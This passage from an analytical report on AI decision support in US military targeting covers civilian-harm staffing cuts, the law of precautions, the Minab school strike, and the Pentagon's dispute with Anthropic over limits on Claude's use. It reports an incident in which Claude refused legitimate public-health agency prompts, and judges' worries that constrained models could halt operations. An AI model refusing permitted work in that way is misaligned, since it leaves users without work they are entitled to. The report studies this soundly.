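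The centre shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. Central Command's team went from ten to one, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the cuts went against military advice and that a partial restoration is possible. Military officials told the Inspector General that the cuts endangered missions as well as civilians, partly because hitting the wrong target wastes munitions.

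Some of the lost work is hard to replace with software, such as that of red teams, which argue against a proposed target to catch a mistaken identification. Central Command included red-team members and specialists on the civilian environment in its targeting process for an earlier campaign in Yemen. Software can flag an inconsistency, but a red team can ask what the evidence would look like if the target were a school, and can keep asking even after a colonel objects. The Army reopened its red-team school in 2023 but later stopped paying the instructors.

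Staff also advised Central Command on which local organisations in Yemen were reliable sources and helped it prepare its first interview under the programme with someone US operations had harmed. After the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to the command responsible and learned that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon referred Airwars to the centre, which by then had nine staff.

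The AI assistant from the Scarlet Dragon exercise depends heavily on such people because the centre built it from its own guidance and expertise. Nine people may be able to maintain that material, but they will have less time to notice when the assistant gives bad advice.

The full programme might not have prevented any particular strike. It was new, and the Inspector General had criticised its management even before the cuts. For example, the committee in charge did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024. Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm, but nobody has measured this. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have ignored even a fully staffed centre.

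### The official count for 2025

US military operations killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon had counted two killed and two injured in 2024. All of the 2025 casualties came from three strikes in Yemen in April.

| Date | Place | Killed | Injured |
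|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Sanaa | 5 | 25 |
| 17 April | Ras Isa port | 80 | 171 |
| 28 April | Near Saada | 68 | 47 |

The count covers only cases in which the military has concluded that its weapons "more likely than not" harmed civilians. On 1 February 2026 the military was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen, and three reports from Somalia remained open. Airwars found at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents in Yemen that spring.

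The two counts are close for the attacks they both cover. Airwars counted at least 84 deaths at Ras Isa and three or four in Sanaa, where the Pentagon accepted five. Most of the difference between 153 and 224 therefore probably comes from incidents the Pentagon has not accepted, rather than from different death tolls for the same attacks.

The Pentagon also counted no civilian casualties from its strikes on boats that it says carried drug traffickers in the Caribbean and Pacific. By July 2026 those strikes had killed more than 220 people, whom The Intercept describes as civilians. The official definition excludes people who have lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities, so the disagreement is about who counts as a civilian. Airwars adds that the Pentagon recognised no harm from declared strikes in Nigeria and Syria in the report. Deaths in the 2026 war with Iran will belong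 in next year's report.

According to Airwars, Hegseth told Congress in May 2026 that no country takes more measures than the United States to minimise civilian casualties. Few other militaries publish a count of civilian casualties, and Airwars calls the annual US report a positive example, though publishing a count does not in itself prevent deaths.

The rise from two deaths to 153 is not evidence about AI, because the report does not indicate whether AI helped choose any of the targets. In 2025 the United States also fought a seven-week campaign in Yemen with more than 1,000 strikes, and began cutting its civilian-harm staff. The rules changed again on 30 January 2025, when President Trump replaced the Biden administration's policy for strikes on terrorist targets with the one from his first term, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). Comparing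 2024 with 2025 would therefore have much the same flaw as the Somalia comparison.

### Records that would allow a fair comparison

To compare strikes with and without AI, researchers would need to know what the software did in each case, because finding a vehicle, ranking weapons and summarising reports could each affect civilians differently. Researchers would also need to know the rules in force, the type of target, the weapon, the number of people living nearby and whether staff had planned the strike in advance. Otherwise they might credit the software for a lack of civilian casualties when the target was a desert camp with no civilians nearby.

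The same investigators should assess harm from strikes made with and without AI, preferably without knowing which are which. The data should also include proposals that staff rejected, because they would show whether the software led to restraint. The results should report total deaths as well as deaths per strike, because an increase in the number of strikes can raise total deaths even if each strike kills fewer people.

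The samples must also be large. If 14% of strikes harm civilians without AI and 7% do with it, researchers would need about 300 strikes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Death tolls are harder to compare than the share of strikes that harm civilians, because a few attacks can cause most of the deaths. Two strikes accounted for 148 of the 153 deaths in the 2025 count.

The war with Iran had more than enough strikes for a comparison, but Maven reportedly supported almost all of them, which leaves no comparison group without it. Researchers could instead compare strikes before and after Central Command's changes to the software, as long as the rules stayed the same. They could also give two teams the same old target list, switch on Maven's civilian layer for only one of them, and count how many known civilian sites each team caught. This test would endanger nobody,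 but it would measure missed sites rather than deaths.

All of this depends on someone investigating the strikes. In May 2026 Admiral Cooper said that Central Command knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used in Iran, and could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard disclosure on intelligence products that AI has generated. If each target's file kept that disclosure through to the strike, the military could answer the question it could not answer about al-Rawi. The database that might have linked such files to reports of civilian harm was due on 1 October 2025, but the Army stopped funding it when its developers had finished three of five planned test versions.

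## Legal duties and responsibility for a wrongful strike

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, allows some attacks that kill civilians and forbids others, so the number of civilian deaths alone does not determine whether anyone broke the law. It places duties on the people who plan, approve and carry out an attack, whatever software they use.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

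*Distinction* means directing attacks only at fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Old records are therefore dangerous, because a barracks in 2013 may be a school in 2026. If attackers are in doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school, they must presume it is civilian.

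*Proportionality* prohibits an attack on a military objective if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule sets no maximum number of deaths, so a commander has to judge each attack.

*Precautions in attack* are the steps that put the other two rules into practice. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm. They must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

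The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, argues that its main targeting rules bind all three anyway as customary law, meaning practice that states accept as legally required. Boothby is a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services. The United States accepts the duty to take precautions as custom, according to Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*

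States disagree about how demanding the duty is. Australia, France and the Netherlands read it as requiring accurate intelligence on protected places before an attack. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires decisions to be made in good faith on the information available at the time, and does not treat poor military judgment as a breach in itself. Since 2023, however, the manual has also required US forces to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

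### The duties in an AI-supported chain

Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that debate has focused on autonomous weapons and comparatively little on decision support. The legal duties apply to any attack. The table shows where each duty falls in the chain, using the example of the lorry with the long covered load.

| Step | Main duty | What it requires for the lorry |
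|---|---|---|
| Choosing the software's data and settings | Constant care | Connect the latest list of clinics and display the age of each record |
| Selecting and nominating the target | Distinction and verification | Find out whether the load is a launcher or pipes |
| Comparing weapons | Choosing means that spare civilians | Consider a smaller bomb, or wait until the lorry leaves the clinic |
| Approving the strike | Proportionality | Decide whether the expected harm to patients would be excessive |
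| Ordering and watching | Cancelling or suspending | Call off the strike if a new image shows pipes |

Staff can easily overlook the duty in the first row because they may choose the data months before anyone proposes a target. Platforms of this kind let planners select datasets, and can flag old data and prompt further checks. Marta Bo, one of the two researchers behind the 2025 study, argues in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that failing to set these functions up properly would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

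Software can help with some of these duties by comparing two images or measuring the distance to a clinic, but no measurement shows whether killing three patients to destroy one launcher would be excessive. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that over-reliance on computational models can displace the contextual judgment that proportionality requires, and may normalise civilian harm. In the earlier weapon-assignment example, planners who set the penalty for bombing beside a clinic at 0.5 and reuse it for every strike are using one number in place of a separate legal judgment about each strike.

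### Better tools and feasible checks

Feasibility depends partly on equipment. A force with a drone overhead can watch a house for longer than one with binoculars, so it has to do more to meet its legal duty. Owning good software arguably raises the standard in the same way. In the earlier example, software cut the work of rechecking 1,000 sites from 2,000 hours to 216. A command with 27 analysts and one day could complete only the shorter check. If it owned the software but didn't use it, it would struggle to claim that it had done everything feasible.

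This requires more of armed forces that buy better tools, but only because they can do more with the same resources. They might object that it punishes them for buying those tools, but a stronger objection is that the tool has to work. No commander has a duty to use software that flags half the list at random, and no one has published a test of Maven's new checks.

A command also should not treat the software's check as the most it has to do. In the example, the software missed one of the ten sites that had become civilian. A command with months to prepare could check the remaining targets by hand, starting with the buildings where a mistake would kill the most people.

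*The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI is making the law of targeting more mechanical and more objective. That could be an improvement for verification, because an investigator can more easily establish whether staff compared a target with a recent image than whether they acted in good faith. But it would risk replacing judgment with a fixed number when assessing proportionality.

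### Haste that a commander chose

How much verification is feasible also depends on time, so it matters why time was short. If a launcher is about to fire at a town, the enemy has set the deadline, and staff may have to act on one sensor and a quick look at the no-strike list. But if a commander decides to hit 1,000 fixed sites on the first day and staff can verify only 600 in time, the other 400 remain unverified because of the commander's plan.

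A commander can reply that military reasons, including surprise, count towards feasibility. Hitting every site at once may save pilots' lives by leaving the enemy no time to hide weapons or prepare its defences. This is a good reason to strike quickly once the war begins, but it doesn't explain why nobody checked a building that had stood in the same place for years. Boothby notes that the long build-up before the attack on Iran gave planners "every incentive and opportunity" to choose the first day's targets with the greatest care.

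The duty also applies to each attack separately, so careful work on 999 targets does not excuse a careless strike on the last.

A junior officer with two minutes per target may have done everything feasible in that time. Kumar cites commentators who argue that the duty to gather information can extend up the chain of command, because a senior commander can take steps that a junior one cannot. On this view, much of the duty shifts to whoever chose the fast pace, since that person could have added analysts, delayed the attack or shortened the target list.

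### What the lawyers concluded about Minab

Legal assessments of the school strike depend on keeping three possible conclusions apart.

| Conclusion | What the evidence must show | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable mistake | Staff made the feasible checks and had good reason to believe the building was military | Nobody, although the state may still offer payments |
| Breach by the state | Its forces attacked a civilian building or omitted feasible checks; nobody needs a guilty state of mind | The United States, which owes reparation |
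| War crime by a person | A serious breach, committed by someone with a guilty state of mind | That person |

A reasonable mistake is the hardest of the three to defend on the public evidence. The building was fixed, commercial satellite images showed a play area, and the school had a website. Ordinary checks would have been enough, so lawyers did not need to decide whether AI raises the standard. Rona (2026) concludes in *The Iranian School Strike* that the attack "almost certainly" broke the duty to take precautions. Just Security finds the use of such old data difficult to reconcile with doing everything feasible. According to Kumar, more than 100 US-based international law experts stated on 2 April that the strike probably violated humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch (2026) said that the reported findings could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake".

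The lawyers disagree about whether the strike broke the rule of distinction. Rona doubts that it did if US forces honestly took the building for part of the base. Boothby thinks it appears to have done so, since the building was civilian. Just Security takes a similar view but notes that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief as enough. The dispute matters for criminal law because the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilians deliberately. Its drafters left out failure to take precautions because they found the standard too vague.

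If the crew had already launched the second missile when the first one hit, nobody had a chance to reconsider. If they launched it later, Just Security argues, investigators need to ask whether anyone looked at the result of the first strike.

Iran also had a duty to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, and Boothby considers that it clearly breached this duty by placing a school so close to a military compound. Amnesty International (2026) called on Iran to move civilians away from military objectives where feasible. But one side's breach does not release the other from its own duties.

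### Recklessness and the UN mission's finding

The main dispute about criminal guilt is whether recklessness is enough. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it without good reason, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen. According to Just Security, the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, so neither recklessness nor negligence is enough. Kumar cites a 2003 ruling by the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. US military law generally takes "wilfully" to mean deliberately.

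The UN fact-finding mission applied a recklessness standard. According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), it found that the failures went beyond negligence and that the United States had directed the strikes while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. It classified the strike as the war crime of an indiscriminate attack causing civilian deaths.

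The finding deserves weight as an assessment of the state's conduct, but it would not be enough to convict anyone. The mission's standard was "reasonable grounds to believe", well below proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it had no American records. It also attributed awareness to "the US" as a whole, although that knowledge may have been divided among several people. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note knew the building had changed but apparently did not choose the target, and whoever approved it may never have seen the note. A criminal court would not combine what they knew, and would need proof that one person both understood the risk and went ahead.

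Bo argues that the failure was so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the targeting staff at least consciously accepted the risk. But the signs of a school were obvious only to someone who looked, which weakens this inference. If nobody opened a recent image, the staff may have been grossly negligent without consciously accepting the risk.

CNN's report that senior officers bypassed alerts about old intelligence is therefore the most important lead for a prosecutor. An officer who dismisses such an alert knows that nobody has rechecked the record. Whether the risk was "substantial" may depend on whether a court considers each site separately or the whole list together. Suppose that 1% of old records describe sites that have since become civilian, and an officer waives the recheck for 500 of them. If all 500 are struck, the chance of hitting a civilian site is 1% for any one strike,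 but the chance of hitting at least one is more than 99%. Considering the whole list seems fairer when one order covers it, because the officer made a single decision, though the legal analyses of Minab do not address the point.

### Routes to a court

*The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, November 2026) examined whether the strike broke the law and left US accountability to a second article, *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. The two questions are also separate in practice, since a clear breach may never reach a court.

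Rona writes that the International Criminal Court has no jurisdiction because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the UN mission cannot bring criminal cases. Some other countries can prosecute foreigners for war crimes committed abroad, but they would need a suspect they could arrest.

Rona sees a possible case under the US War Crimes Act, which incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take all necessary steps to spare, as far as possible, buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. Rona argues that a school fits this list, although the rule does not name schools, and that a future administration could prosecute because no time limit applies when the crime caused death. Just Security describes the act more narrowly, as covering murder and intentional serious injury and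 excluding collateral damage. The two accounts stress different parts of the act, and a court would have to read it fairly broadly to convict on Rona's theory.

Dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law, is a more practical charge. According to Just Security, prosecutors would have to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to perform it. They would not have to show that anyone meant to hit a school. But the offence covers only uniformed personnel, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst who left the database uncorrected or a civilian official who set the policy.

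### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn, and in 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. For software that recommends targets, the argument runs as follows:

1. Software cannot answer for a wrongful strike, because it has no legal duties and nobody can punish it.
2. Each person in the chain relied on the software or on somebody else.
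3. Each of them was entitled to do so.
4. People are not responsible for errors they were entitled not to notice.
5. Therefore, nobody is responsible for the strike.

The first two premises fit the public accounts of Minab, in which planners relied on an old database label and some staff reportedly relied on Maven.

The argument fails at its third premise. Just Security explains that, under US doctrine, the duty to confirm that a target is lawful extends beyond the agency that supplies the data to Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander. An officer cannot meet this duty by assuming that a colleague has checked. A commander cannot inspect 1,000 sites, but can ask how many of the records the staff have verified in the past year, and can hold back the sites whose records they have not.

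The argument is more persuasive about punishment. If the analyst, the targeting officer, the lawyer and the commander were each slightly careless, together they could cause a disaster without any of them committing a crime. Rona adds that people who do not expect to answer for mistakes have less reason to prevent them, and calls the diffusion of responsibility itself a risk factor.

*Command responsibility* only partly fills that gap. It makes commanders criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. Just Security describes the test as knowledge or conscious disregard, but under the Rome Statute, conscious disregard applies only to civilian superiors. For military commanders, it is enough that they should have known. The larger obstacle is that a subordinate must have committed a crime, so the doctrine does not apply if everyone below the commander was merely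 negligent.

Commanders and officials can still be liable for their own decisions. Rona thinks those who set the policies behind the strike may be easier to prosecute than those who carried it out, and mentions Defense Secretary Hegseth's attacks on "stupid" rules of engagement. A prosecutor would have to connect such statements to a change in the rules, and then connect that change to the strike on the school.

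*State responsibility* fills the gap on paper. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has joined, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, even if nobody identifies the careless officer or explains how the software works. But enforcement is weak. The UN mission called for full reparations to the victims, but its report is not binding, and the Trump administration had not directly accepted responsibility when the report appeared in September, according to Gulf News.

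The argument most often leaves out the people who configure the system. An officer who decides which databases feed a campaign's target list, or how old a record may be before it must be rechecked, helps plan the attacks, so the duty to verify plausibly covers that work. The case is stronger for a company's engineer who sits in the headquarters and adjusts the list than for one who builds a general tool and never sees a target.

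Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data. This is right about the duty to verify targets, which a military cannot hand to a contractor, but the reply leaves open whether the company made clear what Maven did not check. If users believed the software would flag old records and Palantir knew this, the company had a moral duty to correct them, and perhaps a contractual one. Palantir's failure to do so would not excuse the users, who had the more basic duty to find out what the software did.

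Mistaken strikes also drew weak punishment before Maven. After US forces bombed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because nobody had acted intentionally. Kumar reports that the personnel received only minor discipline. AI can make such cases harder to investigate if nobody records what the software recommended and who relied on it. Bo suggests logging each decision, which would let investigators tell whether an officer dismissed a warning or never received one.

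### Decision support in international negotiations

Diplomats have focused mostly on weapons rather than decision-support systems. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, a group of government experts has been drafting possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's working description covers systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. Maven falls outside that description because a person orders the strike. The group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026, which does not appear to have produced any rule on decision support.

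In December 2024, the UN General Assembly opened a wider discussion by asking governments for their views on military AI, particularly uses other than autonomous weapons. Researchers have also begun to study autonomous weapons and AI decision support systems together. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare how each affects the decision to use force and recommend policies for both.

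The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers decision support. It calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, for training that reduces automation bias, and for testing throughout a system's life. These measures address several of the reported failures at Minab, but the declaration is not legally binding, so victims cannot bring a claim if a state breaks it. It also asks that a state's own defence personnel be able to audit data sources and methods, which would help a military inquiry but would not oblige anyone to show the results to the families.

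## Testing, congressional oversight and suppliers' limits

Lawyers usually examine a strike after it has happened. Testers, members of Congress and software suppliers can act earlier, by finding faults before anyone relies on the software or by refusing to allow certain uses.

### What a test should measure

A test of the software alone uses images or documents with known answers and counts the errors. For the launcher model, the test would measure recall and precision in each landscape where forces plan to use it. A commander also needs to know what happens once people review the output. Suppose an update raises the model's recall from 90% to 98% but also raises the number of flags from 585 to 1,583. Testers who measure only recall would count this as an improvement, even though the same reviewers would have little more than a third as much time for each flag and might approve more ordinary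 lorries.

Testers should therefore run a second test in which real staff use the software under a realistic workload with planted errors, and count the wrong targets the staff approve and the right ones they reject. The same staff should do the task without the software for comparison. Testers should repeat both tests when the software changes.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from a lawsuit over the language model Claude, describes how the Pentagon tested each new version of the model before use. The department and the companies hosting the model ran security tests, then gave it realistic prompts and compared its answers with earlier baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, did not run or supervise the evaluation. This is a sound test of the model, but it would not show whether a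 hurried officer notices a wrong answer.

Frequent updates make testing expensive. To be 95% confident that a team approves fewer than 1% of wrong proposals, testers must plant about 300 errors and see the team approve none of them. At ten minutes per error, the test takes 50 hours. Repeating it for ten landscapes in three kinds of weather takes 1,500 hours. If a new version arrives every two weeks, the total is 39,000 hours a year, or about 20 full-time staff, which a programme of Maven's size could afford.

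Keeping tests current as the software changes is harder. If five parts of a platform each change once a month, on evenly spaced days, no combination of versions lasts longer than about six days, so a two-week test with people would end after the tested combination had been replaced. Commanders could freeze the software during the test, but a frozen vision model can't be updated when the enemy changes its equipment. A reasonable compromise is to run automatic tests on every update, repeat the test with people after large changes, and keep the last tested version ready in case the new one does worse. Somebody has to define a large change in advance, and any definition should include replacing Maven's language model, as the Pentagon did in 2026.

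### A missing oversight plan

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software, and its accompanying guidance to see whether these rules direct a programme office to plan for such things.

The paper examines a hypothetical program called Targeting AI, whose analytic function is based on Project Maven. Targeting AI merges imagery, radar and signals intelligence, and recommends targets to a human operator. The paper takes it through the documents that an office must write before development begins, then does the same for an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights. For each of five concerns, the paper rates the guidance as explicit, partial or absent.

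| Concern | Rating for Targeting AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Partial | No minimum standard for recording where data came from or how good the labels are |
| Testing | Explicit | The advice specific to AI is in supplementary documents that an office may overlook |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking the data, the model and the version in use |
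| Updates | Partial | No set level of decline that triggers retraining or a new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required oversight plan or review |

The Pentagon's AI principles already call for accountability and a way to override or disengage a system. But the pathway doesn't require an Oversight Plan setting out how people will supervise the system, or a review at which officials check that they can. So an office could finish planning without deciding how many proposals one person will handle. The flight planner doesn't need an Oversight Plan because its users can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather.

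Lugo and Davis also warn that an office may treat a changed AI model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks on its performance. They recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI, with required triggers for retraining a model and returning to an earlier version.

The study is good evidence that the rules do not require an oversight plan, but it cannot show whether Maven has one, because a careful office can write a plan without being required to. The study's hypothetical programme also runs custom software near the front, while the Pentagon licenses Maven as a commercial platform. Another limit is that one analyst made all the ratings, from documents collected in November 2025.

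### The Pentagon's independent test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the programme offices would judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The director reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He called some of its functions redundant and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. It is unclear whether the office has since regained any of the lost posts. It does not appear to have published an evaluation of Maven.

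The services and the Chief Digital and AI Office can still test software themselves, and they may know it better than an outsider would. But the AI office is also responsible for Maven and for expanding its use, so it has a reason to prefer good results. Independent testing matters most for the test with planted errors, because a poor score would embarrass the command as well as the supplier.

### Records of who saw what

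After a wrongful strike, an investigator needs to know what was on each person's screen at the time. The database cannot show this if someone has corrected it since, so the platform has to save the database's earlier state.

| Question | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| What did the software propose? | The recommendation, its score, the threshold, and the versions of the model and data |
| What did the reviewer see? | A copy of the screen, including the date of each record and any map layers switched off |
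| Did anyone receive a warning? | The alert, who received it, who dismissed it and the reason given |
| Did a language model contribute? | The user's question, the documents it retrieved and its answer |
| Who decided? | Each approval, refusal and change of label, with a name and time |

In the Minab case, such a log could settle the dispute over the alerts. It could also show whether the reviewer missed the date of the school's record on the screen or the display left it out. If the display left it out, much of the fault lies with whoever designed or configured the display.

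The version numbers matter because they link data, model and release. Lugo and Davis point out that without this link, an office may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from tampered data, a compromised model or an attack on the code. It may also be unable to return with confidence to a version that worked.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. Fifty one-megabyte screen images for each of the 13,000 targets struck in Iran would take 650 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Rejected proposals would add to this, but the total would remain small compared with the drone video that forces already keep.

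Secrecy is a better objection, since the log would put sources, methods and mistakes in one place. Limiting access and keeping a sealed copy outside the command would reduce that risk and stop staff from altering the record. Even a complete log cannot prove that someone paid attention, because an officer who had a file open for ten minutes may have been reading it carefully or talking on the telephone.

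Some use of language models is already logged. The version of Claude made for national security users came with a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitor could not block an answer. Government investigators might be able to use such records if the department kept them.

### What Congress asked after Minab

Members of Congress asked who was responsible for the school strike and what investigators had found. The Pentagon's main public answer was that the inquiry was complex and unfinished, though some members may have learned more in classified briefings.

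Letters from senators in the minority have no legal force. A committee can subpoena documents if its majority agrees, and Congress can attach conditions to funding. It could withhold part of the large sum the Pentagon has requested for Maven until the department delivers the Minab findings and test results for the new checks. The September hearing on military AI had less force because the Tom Lantos commission can take testimony but cannot write legislation.

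The Senate committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require records of the data and logic behind a system's choice of targets, which would help investigators. Its likely weakness is scope, because if the final text follows the directive on autonomous weapons, it will exclude software that only recommends targets, and the department will still decide how to handle Maven's records. As of early December, the bill does not appear to have become law.

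### The "any lawful use" demand

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than Anthropic's commercial ones. The terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

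That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two bans, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

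At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

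On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal decision is dated 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

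### Two court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She struck down one designation, along with the wider government ban and the order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The law she applied concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but evidence it did not rebut showed that the company could not see the military's prompts or alter a model after delivery. The Pentagon then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other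 "black box" model.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

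The incident behind this worry occurred in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial model, not the government one, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The case shows that a model's training can unintentionally block legitimate work. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic poses a special danger, because rivals' models can also refuse requests or fail unexpectedly. This unpredictability is a reason to test every supplier's model.

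On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, the court does not appear to have decided.

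### The models that replaced Claude

By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on its classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). In September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

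Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Preferences and speed are useful to know, but they do not measure how often a model omits a clinic from a summary. Michael and Sankar also both had an interest in describing the change as smooth. The department does not appear to have published error rates for the old or new models.

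Michael made a good argument for using several suppliers, whatever the merits of the dispute. A military that depends on one model has no alternative if that model falls behind. Several models would also let staff compare answers to the same question, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. But each additional model means more versions to test.

### Whether a supplier should limit military use

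The case against suppliers' limits begins with democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress and the courts can restrain one, but a company's executives answer mainly to its owners. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that operations become uncertain when the supplier of an essential tool reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. If that account is accurate, the arrangement would be unworkable in combat, but Lin found no evidence that the company sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

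Suppliers' limits can also change. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke at the appeal hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Limits can also be loosened, as when Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

The best argument for limits is that a manufacturer often learns how its product fails before its customers do. An engine maker may refuse to certify an engine for a use it has not tested, and nobody thinks this gives it control over military operations. "Lawful" is also a low standard where the law is old or vague, and the government's own lawyers usually interpret it first. Supporters of limits can also argue that a company should be free to decline work. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing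 Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

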